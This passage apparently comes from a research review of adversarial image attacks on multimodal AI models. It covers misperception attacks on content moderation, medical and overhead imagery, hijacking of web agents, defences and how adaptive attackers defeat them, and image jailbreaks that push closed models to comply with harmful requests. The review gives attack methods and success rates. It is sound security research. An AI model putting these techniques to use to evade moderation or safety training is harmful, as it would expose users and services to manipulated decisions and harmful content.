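*GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative test on specialised images, because both the source and the target were overhead pictures. Fu and colleagues made 500 pairs of pictures from two collections, UCM and SIRI-WHU, each pair showing two different types of land cover. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255, five CLIP surrogates and a success threshold of 0.5. Their attack succeeded on GPT-5-mini 50.0 percent of the time with source pictures from UCM and 70.6 percent with those from SIRI-WHU.

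With unaltered pictures, the success rate was zero in both directions, so chance resemblance between source and target does not explain the results. The attack also worked on models with specialised training, succeeding between 71 and 75 percent of the time on GeoChat and TeoChat, which were built for overhead pictures.

| Study | Altered pictures | Success means | Closed model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
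| Zhao and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Description resembles the usual target | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 | 97%, 83%, 95% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Overhead pictures | Description resembles the usual target | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 | 93%, 73%, 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Any wrong diagnosis | GPT-4.1 | 61% |
| Fu and colleagues | Overhead pictures | Description resembles another overhead scene | GPT-5-mini | 50%, 71% |

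Making a model mistake one overhead scene for another may be harder than making it mistake the scene for an ordinary photograph. M-Attack succeeded on 93 percent of overhead pictures with GPT-4o in Zhao and colleagues' test, but on only 12 and 20 percent with GPT-5-mini in Fu and colleagues' test. The tests also used different victim models and success thresholds, so the difference in targets may explain only part of the gap.

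The attacks also ranked differently. The older SSA-CWA did far worse than M-Attack in Zhao and colleagues' test but better in Fu and colleagues', with 30 and 39 percent. Fu and colleagues credit the way SSA-CWA shuffles blocks of the picture during the computation, which exposes the attack to many different layouts. Their own attack also shuffles blocks. Results on ordinary photographs are therefore a poor guide to which attack works best on specialised images.

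### Agents that act on what they see

Software agents use a multimodal model to read web pages and decide what to click or buy, so a misread picture could lead to an action. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) used CLIP surrogates to make models mistake one thing for another, such as an apple for an orange. At a budget of only 8/255, this worked 65.8 percent of the time on GPT-4o and 70 percent on the open model Qwen2.5-VL. These figures measure how often the models misidentified images, which is only the first step towards changing what an agent chooses.

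An earlier test by Wu and colleagues attacked web-browsing agents themselves. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that the attacks altered less than 5 percent of a web page's pixels and succeeded 67 percent of the time. The survey discusses this result alongside both transfer attacks and attacks that use the victim model's gradients, so the 67 percent may not come from transfer attacks alone.

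Adversarial images that make an agent carry out a particular command seem to transfer between models less well than those that make a model give a false description. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) optimised perturbations on one multimodal model and tested them on models with different architectures. Perturbations made on LLaVA succeeded on OpenFlamingo 23.8 percent of the time and on Mini-Gemini (an open model unrelated to Google's Gemini) 18.6 percent of the time.

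The perturbations affected every model tested, even when the agent's action stayed the same. They reduced the negative log-likelihood of the attacker's command (−log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the command) by between 32 and 70 percent. On OpenFlamingo, this score fell from 1.305 to 0.392, which corresponds to a rise in p from about 27 to 68 percent. If it is an average over the tokens (words or parts of words) in the command, a model at 68 percent per token would still produce a five-token command exactly only about 14 percent of the time.

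The difference from the captioning results may be partly because a browser command usually has to be exact, while a description can vary in its wording and still count as a success. The victim models also differed, so the results do not establish that commands are always harder to transfer.

An agent with long-term memory could also store a false description of a picture and rely on it later, so the picture could do harm long after the user shared it. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) tests this by using a version of FOA-Attack to alter pictures in conversations with such agents.

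### Evidence from real use

Most of the tests on closed models go through an API, the interface that lets a program query a model. Nie and colleagues reached their closed models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies. These tests show that the perturbations still work after any processing the companies apply to a picture between the API and the model. Li and colleagues also published screenshots in which GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.0 and two versions of Claude described target content in ordinary chat windows. The screenshots show that the attack can work outside an API, but not how often it does.

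An API test covers only the model. A photo-sharing site may also shrink or recompress a picture before any model sees it, compare it with known forbidden pictures, consider the account's history, or send doubtful cases to a person. A hospital would normally have a radiologist look at the X-ray. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate of 1 percent therefore does not mean that 99 percent of altered unsafe pictures would get past a site that uses it. Real services are not necessarily safer, though, since a site might use a cheaper model that is easier to mislead.

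The attacks also differ in the access they require. Anyone can upload an altered picture to a website, so content moderation is a realistic target. Zhang and colleagues' medical scenario requires the attacker to compromise a scanner, a hospital's image archive or its network. An attacker with that much access could replace the X-ray altogether, although a slight alteration might be harder to notice.

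Neither Nie and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report an attack on a real service or a response from any of the companies whose models they tested. The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, because both papers are laboratory studies, not surveys of incidents. A successful attack might also leave little trace, since the service's records would contain an ordinary-looking picture and a fluent explanation of why it was safe.

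## Tests of defences and of longer reasoning

A site can try to destroy the perturbation in an altered picture by processing the picture before passing it to a model. In tests on closed models, ordinary compression has done little, smoothing has helped more against older attacks than newer ones, and heavy purification with a diffusion model has stopped the attacks almost completely. But the attackers in these tests did not expect a defence. Letting the model reason for longer has made hardly any difference.

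### Compression and smoothing

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns. It rounds off the fine patterns most heavily, and people rarely notice the loss. Adversarial perturbations often consist largely of fine patterns, so recompressing a picture might remove the perturbation.

Smoothing also aims to remove the adversarial perturbation. A smoothing filter replaces each pixel value with the average of its neighbours, a weighted average that favours the nearest pixels (Gaussian smoothing), or the median. Comdefend, a defence from 2019, uses a neural network to compress the picture and then rebuild it, ideally without the perturbation.

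Jia and colleagues tried all of these on pictures from M-Attack and from their own FOA-Attack. The table gives success rates at the 0.5 threshold.

| Defence | M-Attack on GPT-4o | FOA-Attack on GPT-4o | M-Attack on Claude 3.5 | FOA-Attack on Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 81% | 10% | 16% |
| JPEG | 60% | 75% | 9% | 14% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 57% | 72% | 2% | 3% |
| Median smoothing | 39% | 59% | 3% | 4% |
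| Average smoothing | 38% | 59% | 2% | 5% |
| Comdefend | 35% | 61% | 2% | 6% |

(The rates with defences are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 pairs, so the first row uses the 100-pair results without a defence.)

On GPT-4o, the median and average filters removed nearly half of M-Attack's successes but only about a quarter of FOA-Attack's. On Claude 3.5, they left almost no successes for either attack, though both had few to begin with. The results on Gemini 2.0 were in between. FOA-Attack succeeded on 53 percent of 1,000 pairs without a defence and on 36 to 50 percent after smoothing. It succeeded on 58 percent after JPEG compression, so that defence evidently didn't help.

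Jia and colleagues do not report how wide the filters were or how strongly they compressed the pictures, and both matter a lot. They also write that M-Attack scored below 10 percent on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 under Comdefend, but their table shows 35 and 37 percent.

Zhao and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 75, a common setting, as a defence against M-Attack-V2. At the 0.3 threshold, the attack's success rate barely changed on GPT-4o (99 to 97 percent) and Claude 3.7 (67 to 68 percent), but it fell from 97 to 82 percent on Gemini 2.5.

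Compression removed some detail from the false scene. The share of GPT-4o's answers that mentioned every keyword for the target fell from 40 to 20 percent, though nearly all the answers still matched its general theme.

Zhao and colleagues write that earlier attacks degrade substantially under JPEG compression. That seems inconsistent with the results for M-Attack, which still succeeded on 91 percent of compressed images with GPT-4o, compared with 95 percent of uncompressed ones in Li and colleagues' original test. Most of the other attacks they compared barely worked on these models even without compression.

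Many websites recompress uploaded photographs, but these results suggest that this won't protect the models they use, at least from perturbations as large as 16/255.

### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that learned to remove noise from pictures. Purification uses it as a filter. The defender first adds random noise to the incoming picture:

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · n

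Here x is the picture, n is the noise, and a_t is a number that starts near 1 and shrinks as the number of noise steps t grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The noise is meant to drown out the adversarial perturbation, and because the model learned from ordinary pictures, it should restore the panda's fur but not the perturbation.

Zhao and colleagues tested a version called DiffPure with 25 and 75 steps, again at the 0.3 threshold:

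| Defence against M-Attack-V2 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Purification, 25 steps | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Purification, 75 steps | 7% | 6% | 8% |

After 75 steps the attack had essentially failed. Its success rates of 6 to 8 percent are close to what chance resemblance between two pictures can produce at this threshold. Zhao and colleagues point out that M-Attack-V2 was still the most effective attack, but it led AnyAttack by only one to three percentage points.

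Zhao and colleagues do not give their noise schedule, but a rough calculation helps explain the difference between 25 and 75 steps. On a 1,000-step schedule that many diffusion models use, the noise has a standard deviation of about 12 colour levels after 25 steps and about 31 after 75. The perturbation moves each value by at most 16 levels, so the noise would be somewhat weaker than the attacker's largest possible change after 25 steps and about twice as strong as that change after 75.

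They also describe the heavier setting as approaching image regeneration. If they used that schedule, this seems slightly overstated. A photograph with that much noise is very grainy, but most people could still tell a panda from a dog. Small print and fine texture would be harder to make out, and the diffusion model would have to make some of them up.

The same defence worked much better for some victim models than for others. After 25 steps, M-Attack-V2 kept 73 percent of its successes on GPT-4o, 58 percent on Gemini 2.5 and only 30 percent on Claude 3.7. The older M-Attack fell to 43 percent on GPT-4o. A hundred pictures per cell are too few for a firm conclusion, but one simple explanation fits these results. An attack that succeeds nearly 100 percent of the time can have a wide safety margin, so it still works when the perturbation is weakened, whereas the attacks on Claude 3.7 had little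 margin to lose. If so, a defence that does well against one year's attacks may do only moderately well against the next year's.

### The cost to ordinary pictures

A low attack success rate does not show that a defence is worth using, because turning every picture into a grey square would also bring the rate to about zero. Evaluations should also measure how well the model describes the true content of an altered picture after processing, and how much worse it performs on ordinary pictures. Jia and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues report neither measurement.

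Blurring and purification probably have drawbacks. Reading text and charts requires fine detail, so a blur that leaves a dog recognisable could make a receipt unreadable. Purification could also damage specialised images, since a diffusion model trained on everyday photographs might remove a small abnormality from an X-ray along with the perturbation. It also requires running a second large model on every image.

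### Encoders trained on adversarial images

Adversarial training leaves the picture alone and changes the vision encoder. During training, an attack repeatedly looks for the perturbation that does the most damage, and the training then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce that damage. One form of the objective is

minimise over θ: average over x of max ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

where f₀ is the original encoder, f_θ is the new one, and the maximum runs over all perturbations δ within a budget ε. In the panda example, the new encoder should give the altered photograph nearly the embedding that the old encoder gave the clean one.

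Adversarially training the encoder takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, because each step includes an attack. The encoder also learns to ignore small changes in general, including some that matter, such as the difference between a 3 and an 8 in a scanned table. And it learns to resist perturbations only up to the budget used in training, so an encoder trained at 4/255 may well fail at 16/255.

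Outsiders can't replace the encoder inside GPT or Claude, so they have to test hardened encoders on open models. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, untargeted attacks transferred well between hardened CLIP-based encoders. Hardening had evidently not removed the weaknesses these encoders share, and an attacker could use a public hardened encoder as a surrogate.

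### Attackers who expect the defence

All the compression, smoothing and purification results above come from attacks computed without the defence. That is a realistic test if the attacker has no idea what a site does to its pictures. Someone who does know, or guesses, can include the processing in the computation. If D is the defence, the attacker looks for a perturbation that maximises

cos( f(D(x + δ)), f(t) )

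so that the picture resembles the target after processing. When D is a blur, fine patterns no longer earn anything, and the optimisation shifts towards coarse patterns that the blur leaves intact.

An attacker who knows the defence can still use the original adversarial image, so this knowledge can't make their best available attack worse. The success rates in the two tables are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a determined attacker would achieve. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested how much higher such an attacker's success rate would be.

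The closest evidence is that cropping helps M-Attack and changes of brightness and colour help IAU-FOA. Neither technique was a response to a defence, but their benefits suggest that attackers can prepare a perturbation for a known distortion, probably including a fixed blur.

Purification might hold up better. It adds different noise each time, and computing gradients through many diffusion steps is slow, so the attacker would have to average over many slow runs. Strong noise may also overwhelm any pattern that fits within the perturbation budget. Purification should therefore be tested against an attacker who has prepared for it, and the 7 percent on GPT-4o shouldn't be treated as a substitute for that test.

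### Longer reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some let the user choose how much. A model that thinks for longer might notice that the details of a picture don't fit together. The cleanest tests keep the model and the attack the same and change only the reasoning:

| Attack and victim | Threshold | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
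| M-Attack on Claude 3.7 | 0.3 | 37% (off) | 35% (extended) |
| M-Attack on GPT-5 | 0.3 | 98% (low) | 93% (high) |
| FOA-Attack on GPT-5 | 0.3 | 94% (low) | 96% (high) |
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5 | 0.3 | 100% (low) | 99% (high) |
| O-Attack on GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 64% (none) | 70% (high) |

The first row comes from Li and colleagues, the GPT-5 results from Zhao and colleagues, and the last row from Nie and colleagues.

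Nie and colleagues conclude that more reasoning offers no reliable defence and can even amplify the errors. The first claim is well supported, but the evidence for the second is weaker. With 100 pairs, the 6-point difference between 64 and 70 percent would have a margin of error of about 13 points. They also show a picture that GPT-5.5 described correctly enough without reasoning and misread with high effort, but models can give different answers to the same picture on different tries, so this one example is little evidence that reasoning caused the error.

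Some results faintly suggest that longer reasoning offers some protection. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 98 to 96 to 93 percent as reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high, and the share of answers with at least one target keyword fell from 89 to 85 to 80 percent. FOA-Attack showed no such decline. Even if the effect is real, it stopped the attack for only a few images in a hundred.

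Models built for reasoning have been about as easy to mislead as others. M-Attack succeeded on 94 percent of pairs with OpenAI's o1, and M-Attack-V2 on 98 percent with its successor o3, almost the same as their rates on GPT-4o. At the stricter threshold, Jia and colleagues measured 81 percent for FOA-Attack on both o3 and GPT-4o. They suggest that reasoning models may be even less resistant than ordinary ones, but their results don't show this, because M-Attack succeeded less often on o3 than on GPT-4o (67 against 73 percent). These comparisons are less informative than those in the table, because the models may differ in their vision encoders as well as in how they reason.

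Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report high success on reasoning models too, including 60 percent for VISTA on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking. However, all six of their figures for M-Attack are identical to those Jia and colleagues had published, although two of the three victim models have different names and the success threshold differs. Their VISTA figures for o3 and Gemini also match those Jia and colleagues gave for FOA-Attack. Separate experiments would hardly ever agree so exactly, so these results should not count as independent evidence until someone explains the overlap.

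### Reasoning from a corrupted picture

Zhao et al. and Jia et al. offer much the same explanation. The model reasons in text after the vision encoder has processed the image, so if the encoder represents a panda as a dog, the model will reason about a dog, however long it reasons.

The amount of reasoning made little difference on Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, as one would expect from the main result.

The explanation fits o3's behaviour less well. Zhao and colleagues sorted its responses into three types: no reasoning, simple reasoning, and reasoning in which it zoomed in. In their zoom-in example, o3 flagged the central area of the picture as uncertain and inspected it more closely, but its final answer was still close to the target.

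So the encoder's output still contained some evidence that something was wrong, but o3 did not draw the right conclusion from it. The question-answering tests also suggest that some evidence got through, since models still answered some questions about the original scene correctly. A corrupted encoding explains why the false reading is the most natural one, but it doesn't fully explain why a model that has noticed something odd still gives that reading.

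Unlike reasoning in text alone, zooming in makes the encoder process a new, enlarged crop from scratch, which gives it a second chance to see the panda. M-Attack-V2 is well suited to withstand this because it computes its perturbation on enlarged crops. Zooming in on a much smaller area than the attack's crops might work better, as might checking whether several crops show consistent content.

The prompt may also matter. Jia and colleagues only asked the models to describe the image, which gives a model no reason to treat an odd texture as a sign of tampering. An easy experiment would be to tell the models that some pictures have been altered and ask them to flag any that seem to be. The test should include unaltered pictures, to measure how often the warning leads a model to flag them wrongly.

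## Experiments with images meant to make models comply with harmful requests

Until recently, an image jailbreak made on one model had almost no effect on others. In 2026, researchers reported much better transfer, with success rates above 40 percent on current closed models. Some of this progress is real, but some probably reflects easier tests, because most of the closed-model results were reported without measuring how often the model would have complied anyway.

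### The 2024 study of open models

In their study of more than 40 open models, Schaeffer and colleagues made each image with one set of requests and tested it on another. With AdvBench, they used 416 requests to make the image and 104 to test it. Claude 3 Opus scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these scores to a scale from 0 to 1. They also tried two specialised classifiers as judges, but dropped them because the classifiers' verdicts often differed from their own.

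They first attacked 30 models one at a time. Each image worked on the model it was made for within 500 optimisation steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training, but none worked on any other model. They then made images using three sets of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its set and took about as many steps as an image made for one model, but it failed on every model outside the set. By contrast, adding a second or third surrogate clearly helps misperception attacks.

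Schaeffer and colleagues next looked for conditions that should make transfer easier, and found two partial exceptions. In one, four models started from identical weights and differed only in whether their training included extra datasets. An image made on the model without the extra data raised the average score on the other three from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent on the model it was made for.

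The other exception involved checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. An image made on a checkpoint saved after one pass through the training data worked less and less well on later checkpoints. On the checkpoint saved after three passes, the score was about 40 percent, not far above the roughly 30 percent for an image with no attack.

Attacking many models closely related to the victim worked much better. With eight models that each differed from the victim in one or two details of training, the scores came close to the maximum. But the images did not transfer at all to a related model whose training had begun with a separate stage for the projector, even though it had started from the same weights.

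This method requires near-copies of the target model, and nobody outside OpenAI has near-copies of GPT. A company whose product uses a lightly retrained open model may be more exposed, because anyone can download the original and make variants of it.

The study also shows why attacks should be compared with the success rate without an image. Niu and colleagues had earlier reported image jailbreaks that transferred between open models, but they gave no such baseline. They also counted any answer that did not begin with a stock refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense could count. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of the published example requests to the same victim model without an image, it wrote nearly the same answer. They also found that random sampling alone changed success rates on many models by about 10 percentage points.

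They did not rule out the existence of transferable image jailbreaks. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and wrote that a different way of optimising the images might have changed the findings.

### Models that turn pictures into tokens

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, tested a different kind of model, Meta's open Chameleon family, which converts each picture into 1,024 tokens and processes them together with the text tokens. That conversion has no usable gradients, so Rando and colleagues computed their images using a smooth approximation of it.

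The best image drew harmful answers to 72.5 percent of 80 requests not used to make it, compared with 2.5 percent for the requests alone. It never succeeded on the larger Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6, an unrelated model, it succeeded on 10 percent of requests, compared with 8.8 percent with no attack, a difference of one request.

The 72.5 percent figure comes from a type of image that seems to work only while the approximation stays in place. In a related test with a separate image for each request, this type's success rate fell from 70 percent to zero once Chameleon converted the images normally. An image that fails on the unmodified source model is unlikely to transfer. A second type still succeeded 47.5 percent of the time in that test but transferred no better, so its failure to transfer is more informative.

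Strings of text computed on Chameleon did transfer, raising the rate on LLaVA-1.6 to as much as 41 percent, so LLaVA-1.6 was not too well trained to jailbreak. Chameleon-30B may have been, since it refused nearly everything and the rate reached only 6 percent even with the text strings.

### Better transfer between open models

In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the optimisation from relying on features specific to the source model. They counted an attack as successful if any of up to 100 different images worked for a request. Images made on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded on 28 to 92 percent of requests with three open models of similar design, but on only 2 to 28 percent with Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL. They tested a single image per request on only one request set, where the success rates were 26 to 55 percent for the three similar models and 1 to 4 percent for the other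 two.

The clearest evidence of transfer comes from UltraBreak (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*). It uses one surrogate, Qwen2-VL, to search for a single image that works for all requests, even when moved or rotated. The search rewards any answer close in meaning to compliance instead of one exact sentence. UltraBreak also puts each request into a fixed wording that encourages the model to comply, so the image's effect has to be judged by comparing results for that wording with and without the image. The table gives success rates on AdvBench's 520 requests, as scored by a language model.

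| Victim | Plain request | Wording, no image | Wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2% | 10% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21% | 91% | 93% |
| Kimi-VL | 4% | – | 30% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the wording accounted for nearly all of the effect, so that result is little evidence about the image. On the first three models, the image added between 28 and 62 points. GLM-4.1V comes from a different developer than the surrogate, and the requests used to make the image came from another collection. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this sort of transfer and did not find it.

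The attack still works less well on other models than on the surrogate. A second scoring system, which rates answers from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they are, gave an average of 0.45 on the surrogate, 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 on GLM-4.1V. Transfer also tended to weaken as the target model got larger, which suggests the attack would be less effective against large closed models.

The gains look smaller on milder requests because the models already answered many of them. UltraBreak raised the average share of requests that the five victim models answered from 41 to 71 percent on SafeBench and from 35 to 59 percent on MM-SafetyBench, which has 1,680 requests in 13 categories.

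### Pictures made for a single request

In their main tests, two attacks from the second half of 2026 make a separate image for each request, which is easier because the image can contain something relevant to that request.

*Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called TA-SPA. It starts from a picture that matches the request and shifts the picture's CLIP embedding towards the request's text, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Like a misperception attack, it matches embeddings and needs no language model as a surrogate, but its purpose is to make the model comply.

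On three older open models, TA-SPA succeeded on 57 to 82 percent of requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. They compared attacks on 40 representative requests. A control experiment on one of the models, MiniGPT-4, shows how much of this the perturbation contributed:

| Picture sent with the request | Success on MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Matching picture, unaltered | 45% |
| The same picture with random noise | 46% |
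| The same picture altered by TA-SPA | 60% |

The perturbation raised the success rate by 15 points to 60 percent, so three quarters of the successes would probably have happened with the unaltered picture. If the control also used 40 requests, the difference is six requests. The 60 percent is supposedly an average over three request sets, but the separate results for MiniGPT-4 average 70 percent, and only the MM-SafetyBench result is 60. The success rate also depends on the judge. In a separate check, it was 77 percent by majority vote of five human volunteers, but 65 and 68 percent according to two other language models.

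*Jailbreak Connectivity*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), reports the highest transfer rates on current models. Their attack searches for a connected range of images that all work on one open model, and favours those that small classifiers predict will also work on other models. They tested requests from the 13 categories of MM-SafetyBench, had GPT-6 judge the answers, and averaged five runs. Images made on Qwen3-VL succeeded on 70 percent of requests with InternVL3.5 and 79 percent with Gemma 3. When they sent the requests as plain text, both models complied about 5 percent of the time.

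However, this is not pure transfer, because the attacker has already queried the victim model with jailbreak images and trained the classifiers on its responses. Removing the classifier that predicts refusals lowered the success rate from 70 to 39 percent on InternVL3.5 and from 79 to 56 percent on Gemma 3.

The new method also accounts for little of the improvement over earlier results. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran FORCE on the same requests and the same two victims, it reached 66 and 75 percent, only 4 points below the new method on each. FORCE had done far worse on some of the open models in its own developers' tests, so the choice of source model, victims and requests evidently matters a great deal.

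They also made a single image meant to work across many requests. It succeeded on 34 of 40 new requests with Qwen3-VL and 22 of 40 with InternVL3.5. This fits UltraBreak's evidence that such an image can transfer between open models from different developers.

### Results on closed models

The published rates on closed models range from about 1 percent to nearly 70 percent.

| Attack | Images | Victim | Without the attack | With the attack |
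|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORCE (2025) | Up to 100 per request | GPT-5 | – | 1–3% |
| FORCE | Up to 100 per request | Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 1–5% |
| FORCE | Up to 100 per request | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 6–19% |
| UltraBreak (Feb. 2026) | One for all requests | GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% |
| UltraBreak | One for all requests | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| UltraBreak | One for all requests | Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
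| TA-SPA (Aug. 2026) | Separate for each request | GPT-4o | – | 52% |
| TA-SPA | Separate for each request | Gemini | – | 69% |
| TA-SPA | Separate for each request | ERNIE | – | 36% |
| Jailbreak Connectivity (Oct. 2026) | Separate for each request | GPT-5.6 | – | 42% |
| Jailbreak Connectivity | Separate for each request | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 47% |

FORCE's low rates on GPT-5 are, if anything, too generous. On one set of 100 requests, it succeeded twice and used an average of 98.02 images per request. The 98 failures used 100 images each, or 9,800 in total, which leaves two images for the two successes. Both requests therefore worked with the first image. The simplest explanation is that GPT-5 would have answered those two requests with any picture attached. Lin and colleagues required that an answer contain no refusal phrase and that a classifier rate it harmful. (The classifier is one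 of the two that Schaeffer and colleagues had found unreliable.)

UltraBreak's results are the only ones in the table with a baseline. Its gains of 10 to 14 points look modest. The percentages fit a test of about 50 requests, so each gain comes from only five to seven of them. No single gain is convincing, although all three go in the same direction. Cui and colleagues also left out the most harmful requests to avoid having their accounts blocked, which helps explain why two of the models complied more than a quarter of the time with no attack. The closed-model test never used the special wording without the image, so some or even all of the gain could come from the wording. All three models attacked are small, cheap versions of their makers' models.

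TA-SPA's rates on GPT-4o and Gemini are much higher, but judging by the MiniGPT-4 control, unaltered matching pictures might account for much of them. In the same comparison, FigStep, which writes the request in the picture as readable text, reached 48 percent on GPT-4o and 59 percent on Gemini, only 5 and 10 points below TA-SPA.

Jailbreak Connectivity beat FigStep by much more, with 42 percent against 17 on GPT-5.6 and 47 against 20 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison is meaningful because both were tested on the same models with the same requests. But FigStep can't replace a plain-text baseline, because a model may refuse a request written in a picture that it would have answered as typed text. The 5 percent rate for plain text on open models suggests that the baseline on GPT-5.6 is low too, but it would be better to measure it.

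Some of the requests are questions about law, finance and health, which a model might reasonably answer. Cui and colleagues excluded such topics from SafeBench for that reason. Jailbreak Connectivity's results barely change without them. The rate is 40 percent on GPT-5.6 and still 47 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For illegal activity, the rates were 21 and 30 percent, respectively.

It is also unclear whether the attack used the closed models' answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain how to use classifiers against a model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they label the closed-model experiment with the name of the version that doesn't need classifiers. If they did use classifiers to make the images, the rates are not comparable with those of attacks that never query the target model.

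### The remaining gap

In 2025, images meant to make models comply with harmful requests succeeded far less often than images meant to make models misperceive content, but the gap is smaller now. On GPT-5, M-Attack-V2 made the model report related content for all 100 of its pictures, while FORCE got compliance with at most 3 percent of requests in any set. On GPT-5.6, IAU-FOA had a misperception rate of 56 to 61 percent at the stricter threshold, and Jailbreak Connectivity had a jailbreak rate of 42 percent. On Gemini 3.1, the rates were 81 percent for O-Attack and 47 percent for Jailbreak Connectivity.

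These figures put the gap at 14 to 19 points on GPT-5.6 and 34 points on Gemini 3.1. The gap is smaller on GPT-5.6 than it was on GPT-5 because the compliance rate is higher and the newer model is harder to mislead about a picture's content. These gaps are only rough estimates, since the two kinds of rate measure different things.

The gap between misperception rates and jailbreak rates is probably wider if we count only the effect of the altered pixels. A model almost never describes the attacker's target when shown an unaltered picture, so nearly all of a high misperception rate comes from the perturbation. Jailbreak rates include requests that the model would have answered anyway, and sometimes the effect of special wording or a relevant picture. For a single image meant to work with many requests, the best evidence on closed models is UltraBreak's gain of 10 to 14 points, though some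 of that gain may come from the wording.

The gap is clearly closing between open models. UltraBreak's image raised compliance by tens of points on models from several developers, and a control rules out the wording as the main cause on most of them. The gap is probably closing on closed models too, but the size of the change is uncertain because the evidence comes mainly from Jailbreak Connectivity's two results. Running FORCE on GPT-5.6 with the same requests would help clarify this, since FORCE nearly matched the newer attack on open models. If FORCE also came close to 42 percent on GPT-5.6, the choice of requests and source model would explain most of the rise since 2025.

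Very little of this evidence concerns Claude. Neither of the attacks from the second half of 2026 was tested on it. The latest version tested in these experiments is Claude Sonnet 4, on which FORCE succeeded at most 5 percent of the time. Misperception attacks on Claude became far more successful between versions 4.0 and 4.6, but it is unknown whether image jailbreaks also became more successful.

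## Theories of why misperception transfers better than compliance

No theory explains the whole gap, but one fairly simple account fits most of the evidence. A misperception attack makes a picture resemble something that every model has learned to recognise, while an image jailbreak usually relies on a reaction that training has not made consistent across models. Nobody has tested this account directly. It builds on a theory from Gupta and colleagues, which explains why image jailbreaks fail to transfer but has trouble explaining why misperception attacks do transfer.

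Gupta and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. A data-space attack changes an input that all models receive in the same form, such as the words of a prompt. A representation-space attack changes the numbers inside a model. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer, whereas representation-space attacks generally transfer only if the models' internal representations line up, a condition they call geometric alignment.

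### Two networks that compute the same function

They prove a simple case. A network turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second network uses Q⁻¹φ(x) as its internal numbers and Qᵀw as its weights, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two always give the same output, because

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

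This holds for every input, including an altered one, so a data-space attack does exactly the same harm to both networks.

Now suppose the attacker instead adds a vector r to each network's internal numbers. The first network's output changes by w · r, and the second's changes by (Qᵀw) · r = w · (Qr). These two changes can be completely different.

Suppose H = 2 and Q is a 90-degree anticlockwise rotation. If w is (1, 0) and a picture's internal numbers in the first network are (3, 2), that network's output is 3. In the second network, the same picture's numbers are (2, −3) and the weights are (0, −1), so the output is also 3. Adding the push (1, 0) raises the first network's output to 4. In the second network, the same push changes (2, −3) to (3, −3), but the output is still 3 because the push changes only the first number, which has a weight of zero.

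If the attacker instead changes the picture so that the first network represents it as (4, 2), then the second network represents it as (2, −4), and both outputs rise to 4.

For a push of a given length, the most damaging direction is along w. The share of the damage that carries over to the second network is then

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. All of the damage carries over at 0 degrees and none at 90. At 180 degrees the push has the opposite effect.

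Real models have hundreds or thousands of internal numbers at each step. If Q is a random rotation, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random list of H numbers whose squares add up to 1. By symmetry, the average of R² is 1/H. When H is large, R is close to normally distributed, so its average size is about

√(2 / (πH))

With H = 1,024 this is 0.025, so the push has on average about 2.5 percent of its original effect, and half the time that effect is in the wrong direction. The chance that |R| is at least t is no more than 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). Here, the chance of keeping at least a tenth of the effect is at most about 1 percent, and the chance of keeping at least half is below one in 10⁵⁵.

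The chance of strong transfer falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, H. The average size of the harm falls much more slowly, as 1/√H, so going from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions only halves it. Gupta and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the size of the harm falls exponentially.

They acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. The networks also never compute exactly the same function, and this difference matters more for image jailbreaks.

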